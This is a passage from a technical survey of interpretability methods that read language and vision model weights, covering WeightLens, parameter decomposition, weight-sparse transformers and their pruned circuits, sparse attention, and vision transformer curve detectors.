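Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to get descriptions of features from virtual weights with as little data as possible. The usual automated method collects the texts that most excite a feature and asks another language model what they have in common. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers from the bottom up:

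1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens that stand out, by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 and 4.5 in the other models.
2. It computes the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations out, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

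The result is a list of words reduced to their dictionary forms. A researcher can multiply the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens the feature promotes and add them to the list, but WeightLens cannot check these tokens.

The cut-off in step 2 is lenient. The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B have about 16,000 features per layer, so even if the weights from one layer were only normally distributed noise, around 20 features would exceed 3 standard deviations. The run in step 3 has to reject them. This is the step that needs activations, but only on isolated tokens rather than a collection of text. Training the transcoder had already required activations and a collection of text.

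One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B fires on forms of the word "all", but its strongest connections to tokens are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated and do not activate it. Its connections to earlier features make sense. One of the strongest is to a feature in layer 18 whose strongest tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can therefore identify the right word through the earlier feature, but not directly from the embeddings.

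Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared this with an attribution graph for "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer-20 feature. The graph also contained another connection found in the weights, to a feature in layer 16. The embedding of "all" contributed slightly more, 8.91, although "all" was not among the strongest tokens in the weights. The graph's edges include routes through attention heads, which the virtual weight omits. They chose this example to show agreement between weights and graphs, and do not claim that the connections will appear in every text containing "all".

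The check in step 3 can also reject a real connection. For example, a feature in layer 3 fires on Python code that draws charts, and it has a strong virtual weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". These words do not activate the layer 3 feature by themselves, so WeightLens discards them. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but reveals little about its main use.

A language model judged the descriptions for about 250 features per layer. WeightLens scored as well as or better than the activation-based methods on whether a description was clear enough to generate text that activates the feature, and on whether the feature responded more strongly to matching text than to other text. Activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether the feature fires only on what the description covers. This would be expected if many features also depend on context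 that a list of words leaves out. Every method scored low on faithfulness, which measures whether changing the feature changes the model's output as described.

These scores cover only the features that WeightLens could describe, which were 58.8% of those in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Activation-based descriptions of the other features were also poor, so some of the difficulty comes from the features themselves. In Gemma and Llama, the middle layers had the fewest features that a list of tokens could describe, with the fewest of all in layer 12 of Gemma. Most features there respond to very specific contexts, which reach them through attention.

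### Reading neurons without a dictionary of features

In the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) avoids transcoders and sparse autoencoders, arguing that a trained explainer is a second model that people must understand before they can understand the first. Oskin instead reads the weights of ordinary MLP neurons in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained for the study without bias terms. Each neuron reads its input through a row of weights and writes its output through a column.

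Matching a neuron's row against token embeddings works badly beyond the lowest layers, because a token's vector has changed a great deal by then. Oskin therefore builds a table of token vectors for each layer. He places each token at a fixed position in many passages of held-out text, runs the model, and averages the vectors that arrive at the layer's MLP. Multiplying the neuron's row by this table ranks the tokens by how strongly they should activate the neuron. The ranking therefore depends on activations as well as the neuron's weights.

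Oskin compares the top eight tokens in this ranking with the eight that actually drive the neuron most. The introduction gives the agreement as 58.9 percent, or thirty-seven times chance, which implies a chance level of about 1.6 percent. The weights therefore recover between four and five of the eight tokens. The abstract's phrase "58.9 percent above chance" could be read as 58.9 percent better than chance, which would mean only about 2.5 percent agreement, but the introduction's figures rule this out.

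The figure also depends on how one summarises the comparison. Under a different summary, a table of eight training runs of the same architecture gives raw agreement of 33.6 to 38.4 percent for the five runs that converged and 40.7 to 49.2 percent for the three that did not. Oskin warns that a collapsed model looks easier to read, and reports the agreement alongside a measure of how varied the model's internal representations remain. High agreement therefore does not by itself show that a reader has understood a good model.

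Agreement also fades further down the list and eventually falls below chance. This seems to be partly due to the neurons' activation function, GELU, a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero. A sum of −0.75 gives an output of about −0.17, while a sum of −3 gives about −0.004, so a token that the weights rank lower can produce a higher output. In models that Oskin trained with activation functions that preserve order, agreement stayed level down the whole list.

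Even a perfect ranking would leave much of what drives a neuron unnamed, because only somewhat over a quarter of it falls on tokens that form a recognisable category. The rest corresponds to concepts that the model builds internally. Oskin groups these concepts by the earlier components that supply them, and some of the groups are grammatical categories that cannot be seen in the embeddings.

Reading what a neuron writes is harder. Its column of weights alone narrows the answer to about a seventh of the vocabulary, or some 7,000 tokens for one the size of GPT-2's. According to Oskin, a neuron's contribution depends about equally on its weights and on when it fires. He therefore labels a neuron's output by the predictions it drives when the model runs, and can do this for close to half of each model's components. By contrast, once researchers had labelled a curve detector's inputs, they could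 tell from its kernel what it computed.

### Splitting the weight matrices

Neurons, heads and transcoder features may all be the wrong units for reading weights. Parameter decomposition looks for better ones in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and others developed two versions in 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and the cheaper Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

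W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes along one direction, U_c. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the pieces miss, and training keeps it small. The pieces can outnumber the weight matrix's rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition.

Many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Braun and colleagues look for a sum in which the model needs only a few pieces on any token. A small additional network estimates how necessary each piece is for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. It must be possible to remove the pieces marked unnecessary in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output much. This is stricter than requiring only that they can all be removed at once. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both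 leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either alone shifts it by 5, so the method must mark both as necessary.

The researchers cannot try every combination of pieces. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition tested random ones, and VPD also searches for the most harmful ones. Both kinds of test run the model on text, and so does training the network that estimates necessity. So although the decomposition describes the original weights, the choice of pieces comes from activations.

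Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained in the ordinary way. They decomposed all 24 matrices other than the embedding and unembedding into about 10,000 pieces in use, of which a token needed 205 on average. Weighting each piece by its estimated necessity raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. The pieces withstood moderately hostile tests but not stronger ones. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the output differed from the original by 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps by more than 25.

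The 24 matrices include W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in every layer, so the method does cover attention. Earlier parameter decomposition had found induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task. In the language model, a head's QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from W_Q and one from W_K:

W_QK^h = Σ_c Σ_c′ V_Q,c (U_Q,c^h · U_K,c′^h) V_K,c′ᵀ

Here U^h is the part of a piece that belongs to head h, since one piece can span all the heads in a layer. In the model's second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, giving 720 pairs per head. The head's W_QK matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, and its rows and columns have no labels.

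The model uses rotary position embeddings, so the strength of a pair also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For one pair in one head, the strengths at successive distances form a row of numbers much like a one-dimensional convolution kernel, but they feed into an attention score rather than directly into the output. Braun and colleagues can compute these numbers from weights, except for the sign, because a piece's direction can point either way. They take the sign from the piece's average activation on tokens where the piece matters, and admit that they "cheat slightly" in doing so.

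One pair of query and key pieces explains most of the attention to recent tokens. The query piece is necessary on 97% of tokens and the key piece on nearly all of them, and they interact most strongly at short distances, in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece changed little. This is good evidence that the model spreads the behaviour over several heads, which Luger and colleagues had not been able to confirm in a real language model. However, the heads seem to read from largely different parts of the residual stream, so they may be moving different information rather than sharing one task.

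Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "was", and interacts strongly with a key piece that responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it" in phrases such as "it is unlikely", but also when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence. As with the skip-trigrams in one-layer models, a product of two matches cannot capture whether the words belong together.

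### Language models as readers of weights

These methods all need a person to choose what to multiply and to interpret the result. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do some of this work when given the weights of small networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated their experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, this time making more attempts and fixing the grading rules in advance.

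Kundu trained three small transformers to predict text one character at a time, on Python code, Japanese written in Roman letters, and English. Each had four layers of six heads. He deleted the embeddings, the unembedding and the final layer normalisation, and gave Claude the remaining 7.1 million weights in a Python session. Claude could do arithmetic on the weights but could not run any part of the network. He asked Claude which heads were induction heads, which attended to the previous token, and what language the model had learned.

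In all 15 runs, Claude analyzed QK and OV matrices, eigenvalues and composition scores in much the same way as Elhage and colleagues had for two-layer models. The prompt did not suggest this approach, but Claude may well have learned it from its training text. Kundu's audit found that Claude never broke the rules by running the network.

Kundu then ran the full models on repeated random characters to find the real induction heads. Each model had one, and Claude had named it in all 15 runs. All three heads were in the last layer, so naming all six heads there would also have found them every time, but Claude was more selective. On the Japanese model it named only the correct head in all five runs. On the other two it usually added two or three heads with much weaker induction scores. It always missed the strongest previous-token head in the Python model because it assumed that such heads must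 be in the first layer.

Claude answered "English" every time when asked about the language. It had measured the approximate number of distinct characters, which was clearly larger for Python, but it explained the difference away and never considered romanised Japanese. Without the embeddings, the weights do not show which character is which, so Claude could identify the mechanism that copies tokens but not the tokens themselves.

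Kundu also gave Claude pairs of fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M, one trained to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. This time the weights included the embedding. Claude multiplied each head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding, and looked for heads that copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". It identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts without running either model. GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four of its attempts in the original study, which may not have included the same information. There were only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Claude's claims about which heads were responsible remain unconfirmed. Those heads failed Kundu's test, but it measured attention to the user's suggestion, so it could not settle whether they copied answer labels.

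Claude Opus 5.5 did worse, even on convolutional networks, when it had only the weights and no way to run calculations on them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave it the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters as text. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but wrongly said the same of three networks trained on pictures of fast food. On a CIFAR-10 network, it correctly found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals.

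Ahmed then changed the order of the ten outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in the standard order, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It had read the grouping from the weights and supplied the labels from memory.

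## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

The weights of ordinary language models are hard to read for two reasons. Attention makes a weight's effect depend on the rest of the text, and nearly every possible connection has a nonzero weight, including many that do nothing useful. Studying transformers that keep their attention heads but have few connections can show how much of the difficulty comes from each cause.

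Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI to predict Python code, using a design similar to GPT-2's. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number kept from all of them over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if training pushes it above the cut-off. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

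Sparsity makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream worth studying. An ordinary transformer's residual stream can be rotated, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing the model's predictions. In a sparse transformer, the same rotation would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights, which the training rule forbids. Gao and colleagues also argue that a neuron with only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many coordinates.

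### Isolating a circuit by pruning

The researchers wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to tell whether a loop began with `for` or `while`. In another, it has to choose between a single and double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task.

The circuits consist of much smaller pieces than the attention heads used in the indirect-object study. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one residual stream coordinate that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning program gives every node a number and keeps the node if that number is positive. It adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the count of remaining nodes. It replaces each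 deleted node's activation with that node's average over the training text. The usual target is a loss of 0.15 nats, roughly the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

The template averages that Wang and colleagues used preserve what the prompts have in common. An average over all training text erases that shared information too, so the circuit must supply it.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with equal prediction error on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task. Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both.

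### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues draw all of them. The model's vocabulary has one token for an opening parenthesis with a double quotation mark and another for one with a single quotation mark. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of the double-quote token sets coordinate 207, and the embedding of the single-quote token sets coordinate 205.
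2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads coordinate 207 and neuron 2790 reads coordinate 205. This takes two weights.
3. Both neurons write to coordinates 985 and 460, which takes four weights. Coordinate 985 becomes positive after either kind of quotation mark. Coordinate 460 becomes positive after a double one and negative after a single one.
4. In layer 10, one key entry of head 82 reads coordinate 985 and one value entry reads coordinate 460, which takes two weights.
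5. The head writes the result to coordinate 83 through the ninth weight. A positive result raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative one raises the logit of the single mark.

The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to an opening quotation mark whatever the current token is. As a made-up example, an opening mark might score 6 and every other token 0.

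| Text before the last position | Share on each opening mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One double mark, 20 other tokens | 0.95 | +0.95 |
| One single mark, 20 other tokens | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| One double mark, 200 other tokens | 0.67 | +0.67 |
| One mark of each kind, 20 other tokens | 0.49 | 0 |

The share of attention on the opening mark still depends on the text, as it does for any attention head. But the model's choice depends on the sign of the result, which doesn't change with the number of other tokens. A reader can therefore learn from the weights what the head does on every text with a single opening mark.

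The nine edges cannot handle the case in the last row, and they also give the model no way to detect that a string has ended. Yet on ordinary code, the layer's output to coordinate 83 was near zero outside strings, so the full model must use more than these nine edges. The two MLP neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in this circuit, so a person could inspect the other 32 one by one.

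Much of this still required activations. The pruning program ran the model on the task prompts to find the nodes. The researchers labelled the nodes by their activations on particular tokens and checked the labels by patching activations by hand, which took about a day for each circuit. They also had to establish that the query was constant. Fixing it at one value over all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

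### Counting brackets and tracking variables

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. Head 125 in layer 2 has a query near zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens. It averages a value that is high on opening brackets, which gives a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 attends strongly only if this measure exceeds a threshold, and then raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

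Anyone who understands this algorithm can predict its mistakes. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average, and it did make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A long list should lower the average, since two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.1 among 20, the same as one bracket among 10. The full model did close long nested lists with a single bracket.

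A third circuit tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into the token that gives its type. A head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key to find that token and copy the type. This is K-composition, as in an induction head.

Gao and colleagues counted how many connections someone would have to sort through to find each circuit without a task to guide the search.

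| Circuit | Edges to the rest of the network | Tracing it without task data |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts they left out | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable | 100 | Possibly difficult |

These numbers are still small compared with those in InceptionV1, where a neuron in mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights and readers usually ignore the many small ones. In the sparse models, the connections readers ignore are mostly exactly zero. Even with this sparsity, concepts in the harder circuits were spread over several nodes that also do other things.

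### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple English stories and repeated the main comparison. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, though on one of the three tasks only some did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

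Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes for a similar score. The pruning program can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

Pruning also changed how heads and nodes worked. In one pronoun circuit, a head that attended strongly to the name in the full model attended equally to all tokens after pruning. The circuit still worked because its remaining value entries were active almost only on names. One coordinate was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full model.

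The clearest failure was on a simplified indirect-object task, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned on prompts where the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could do well on these by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name, but this fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on them.

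Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore do not show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, and Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The results do weaken the 16-fold comparison, because a pruning method that favors small circuits may find shortcuts more easily in a sparse model. A comment on Drori's post suggests removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of nodes instead, as parameter decomposition does with pieces of weight matrices.

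Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest standard, which would let each deleted node take any value it has on real text. They argue that setting deleted nodes to their average values is more complete than activation patching. In one of their tasks, the two prompts in a pair share a variable name, so patching between them would overlook the part of the circuit that copies the name.

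### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single weight matters, without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, run the model on text, and record how much its predictions change at each token. They give the most affected passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes short Python functions that return true where the weight should matter. For one weight, the function returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

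The score for a function f is based on four losses. L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L∅ is the loss without the weight. L_f is the loss when the weight is active only at tokens where f is true, and L_¬f is the loss when it is active only at the other tokens.

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_¬f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A good description has a recovery near 1, because the weight is needed where f is true, and an inverse near 0, because the weight does little elsewhere. In this made-up example, L₀ is 2.000 and L∅ is 2.010.

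| Where f is true | L_f | L_¬f | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weight matters | 2.001 | 2.009 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| At a random 40% of tokens | 2.006 | 2.004 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| At every token | 2.000 | 2.010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the researchers reject any function that is true for more than half of all tokens. With this limit, a random function scores at most about 0.5, and a weight must score at least 0.75 to pass.

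Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim keep the best of 100 functions for each weight, so some of the chosen functions will fit the original text by luck. They test each chosen function again on new text. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, they use ten separate samples and require the average score to pass and to be clearly above what an uninformative function would get.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
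|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of nonzero weights only. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, but the robust rates are safer because they account for chance in the choice of text. The models ranked in the same order with each of four language models as judge, although the rates differed by up to 30 percentage points.

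Part of the gap probably reflects how much each weight matters. Removing one weight from a sparse model often has a measurable effect because the model has so few, while few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own. If a computation is spread across a thousand weights, removing them one at a time will reveal little about it, even if the computation is simple.

Neuron 863 in the string circuit detects double quotation marks and has four nonzero input weights. In the same test, the weight in the published circuit scored 0.99. Two others scored 1.00, and their descriptions involved double quotation marks after a colon or a line break, though the effect of one was too small to measure reliably. The fourth scored 0.00. A reader can check all of a neuron's inputs this way, including those that play no part in the task.

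Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only MLP weights for these rates and show just one example from an attention layer. Their results therefore support the claim that density makes weights hard to read, but they don't measure how readable attention weights become. The method also requires running the model many times. It replaces weights with zero and doesn't otherwise use their values, so it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes.

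The functions can use only nearby tokens, so they fail to describe some weights that have a clear purpose. One weight in the string circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight positions back.

### Making attention sparse instead

Weight sparsity simplifies the rule that decides where a head attends. Researchers can also make the resulting attention pattern sparse and leave the weights dense. The method in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, which reduced the number of heads in attribution graphs, adds a gate to every pair of positions in an existing model:

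probability that the gate from j to i is open = σ(q_i · k_j)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks information completely, which softmax cannot do because its shares are never exactly zero. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error near a fixed target.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The average head in the sparse GPT-2 took information from far fewer than one token per position. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In a graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most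 of the influence of "large" on the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original.

The gates also make a head easier to read in one respect, because whether a gate opens depends only on the query and key of its own pair, not on other tokens. But when a gate is open, the attention weight it passes on still comes from a softmax, and the queries and keys still come from dense matrices. The researchers found their circuits by patching activations and drawing attribution graphs, one prompt at a time. Sparse attention leaves fewer heads and tokens to examine on a given text, but it does not by itself make the rule that selects them readable from the weights.

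### Cost and relevance to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

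The obvious objection is that a network trained to use few connections may solve a problem in a way that an ordinary network never would. Its circuits would then reveal little about the models people use.

Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense models behave alike in some respects. Tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are mostly hard for dense ones, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, since some tokens are hard for any model trained on the same text. Their bracket example is more persuasive. They predicted from the sparse circuit that lengthening the list would cause a mistake, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, though a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason. They think it plausible that transformers of all sizes share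 recurring circuit patterns, and hope to study these in sparse models as capable as GPT-3.

The objection matters less for the narrower question about attention. Even if no ordinary model closes strings with a single key entry, the sparse model has attention heads, and a reader can follow what one of them does through nine weights. The size of a head's effect still depends on the text because of softmax, but much of the difficulty in finding and naming the parts comes from dense weights.

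Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse and dense models directly. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, linking the two before every attention and MLP layer with small translators called bridges. Each bridge converts dense activations to sparse ones and back. Training rewards accurate translation and requires the combined system to predict the same tokens as the dense model when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

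The researchers then changed a single coordinate in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. When a string opened with a double quotation mark, they moved the quote-type coordinate toward its value for a single mark, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. Changing a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model holds information about quote type in a direction the bridge can find, but not that it computes or uses that information through the same connections as the sparse model.

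## Vision transformers: the same images with attention between patches

InceptionV1 applies convolution to images, while a language model applies attention to text, so they differ in both architecture and data. A language model's circuits might be harder to read because of attention, or because language is a harder subject than curves and textures. Vision transformers help to separate these explanations because they classify the same kind of photographs as InceptionV1 but use attention heads and MLP layers like those of GPT-2.

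### Patches instead of sliding kernels

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model multiplies each patch by the same matrix to get its starting vector. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) notes that vision transformers usually also add a vector that represents the patch's place in the image. Attention and MLP layers follow. Every patch can attend to every other, because the model isn't predicting a next token that would have to be hidden.

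Applying one matrix to every patch is a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time instead of one. If an object moves by 16 pixels, then before the model adds position embeddings, the next patch gets the vector that the first one had. If it moves by 8 pixels, the grid cuts it differently and the vectors change. In a small example, an image is a row of eight pixels, each patch has four, and the matrix has a single row of weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), whose output is positive when the left half of a patch is brighter than the right.

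| Bright pair moves by | Pixels | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Best response of a kernel that slides one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1100 0000 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 pixels | 0011 0000 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 pixels | 0001 1000 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 pixels | 0000 1100 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer feature in a trained network that responds to L-shaped corners when they line up with the patch grid, but not when they are split across several patches. The feature's label therefore holds for every patch but not for every position in the image, and the model needs other features to detect corners that cross patch boundaries.

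### Curve detectors in a transformer

The same researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of three models. The one they call ViT learned from labelled photographs, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. They and 16 students from outside the field also rated a mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers, such as those for the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, were the hardest to interpret.

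The researchers found curve detectors in the second layer of ViT. Each responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. To test this, they drew images with a curve in each patch, varied the angle and curvature, and plotted each feature's highest activation at every angle. Cammarata and colleagues had used similar plots for InceptionV1. Because each drawn curve sat inside one patch, the test does not show whether the detectors also respond to a curve that crosses a patch boundary. InceptionV1's kernels slide across the image, and its curve detectors respond to arcs several times wider than one of these patches.

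Other features have no counterpart among the InceptionV1 curve neurons. In the early layers, some features are active only on a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows, and together they cover the whole grid. A convolution kernel encodes only relative position, whereas a vision transformer adds position information to each patch, which becomes part of the input to later layers.

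### Circuits between averaged features

To connect the features into circuits, the researchers estimated how much a feature u in one layer affects the model's answer through a feature d in the next:

importance of the edge from u to d = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the logit of the class in question minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over many images. If u is 3, u′ is 1, d rises by 0.5 per unit of u, and m rises by 0.4 per unit of d, the importance is 0.4 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. This calculation is attribution patching applied to one step of a path.

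The method starts with the most important features in the last layer and works backwards, keeping the features in each earlier layer that have the strongest edges to those already chosen. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers removed or rescaled some of the routes by which they flow backwards. The gradient ∂d/∂u, of a later feature d with respect to an earlier feature u, combines every remaining route between the layers, through the attention heads, the MLP layer and the residual stream. The circuit therefore shows that u affects d, but not which head carried the information or why that head attended where it did.

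The researchers also sum each edge's importance over all pairs of tokens, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster. They say this yields explanations like those for convolutional networks. In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the early layers, a feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, and one specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9.

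The same method can explain a feature instead of a class. For a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve, colour-contrast features lead to a line detector, which leads to a simpler curve detector. That curve detector and some line detectors then lead to the layer 3 feature. Similar circuits appear in DINOv2 and CLIP. The order from colour contrast to lines to curves matches the one Circuits describes in InceptionV1, so features seem to build on one another in much the same way when attention replaces convolution.

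The averaging discards the arrangement of the parts, which appears in InceptionV1's kernels as an arc of positive weights. In the made-up arch kernel from the section on curve detectors, the 25 weights add up to 18. If the early detector were equally active everywhere, adding up its effects over all positions would give only a number proportional to 18. The same kernel upside down, which detects a valley, would give the same number. A line feature that raises a curve detector's activation from above and lowers it equally from below would appear to have no effect.

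Like the explanations for InceptionV1, these list which features feed into which, but they contain nothing like a kernel. The researchers acknowledge that some interactions between tokens may be important, such as those involving the class token, an extra token that many vision transformers use to collect information for the final answer.

### How faithful the circuits are

The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 photographs. They measured faithfulness with respect to the class score, and causality, which tests whether the connections are real. To measure causality, they removed a circuit's features in one layer and recorded the average share by which its features in later layers weakened. All figures are percentages.

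| Measure | Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Chosen features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness | Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Faithfulness | Chosen neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness | Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Causality | Chosen features | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Causality | Random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

Features do much better than neurons, and the same search on CLIP's neurons barely beats a random choice. The causality scores are weaker evidence, because removing the chosen features weakens later ones by little more than half, while removing random features already weakens them by about a third. An older method adapted from convolutional networks scored slightly higher on causality for ViT and CLIP, but its faithfulness on ViT was only 56.3%. So a circuit can recover the answer well without describing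 its internal connections equally well.

Each score also combines results for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them. The paper's diagrams include only three features per layer, and the scores do not show how faithful such small circuits are.

The researchers also used the circuits to find misleading cues. In the freight car circuit, one feature responded to graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in the training photographs. Removing one such feature for each of seven classes made the model better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue, raising its score from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that these features influence the model's answers, but not that the rest of each diagram is right.

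### Attention heads that can replace a kernel

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that a self-attention layer with K² heads can express any convolution with a K by K kernel. The proof treats each pixel as a token, and it requires that the attention scores include a term for relative position and that each head have enough dimensions.

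Their proof builds the layer directly. It assigns one head to each position in the kernel, so a 5 by 5 kernel takes 25 heads. It sets the query and key weights that read the content of the image to zero, which leaves only the position term:

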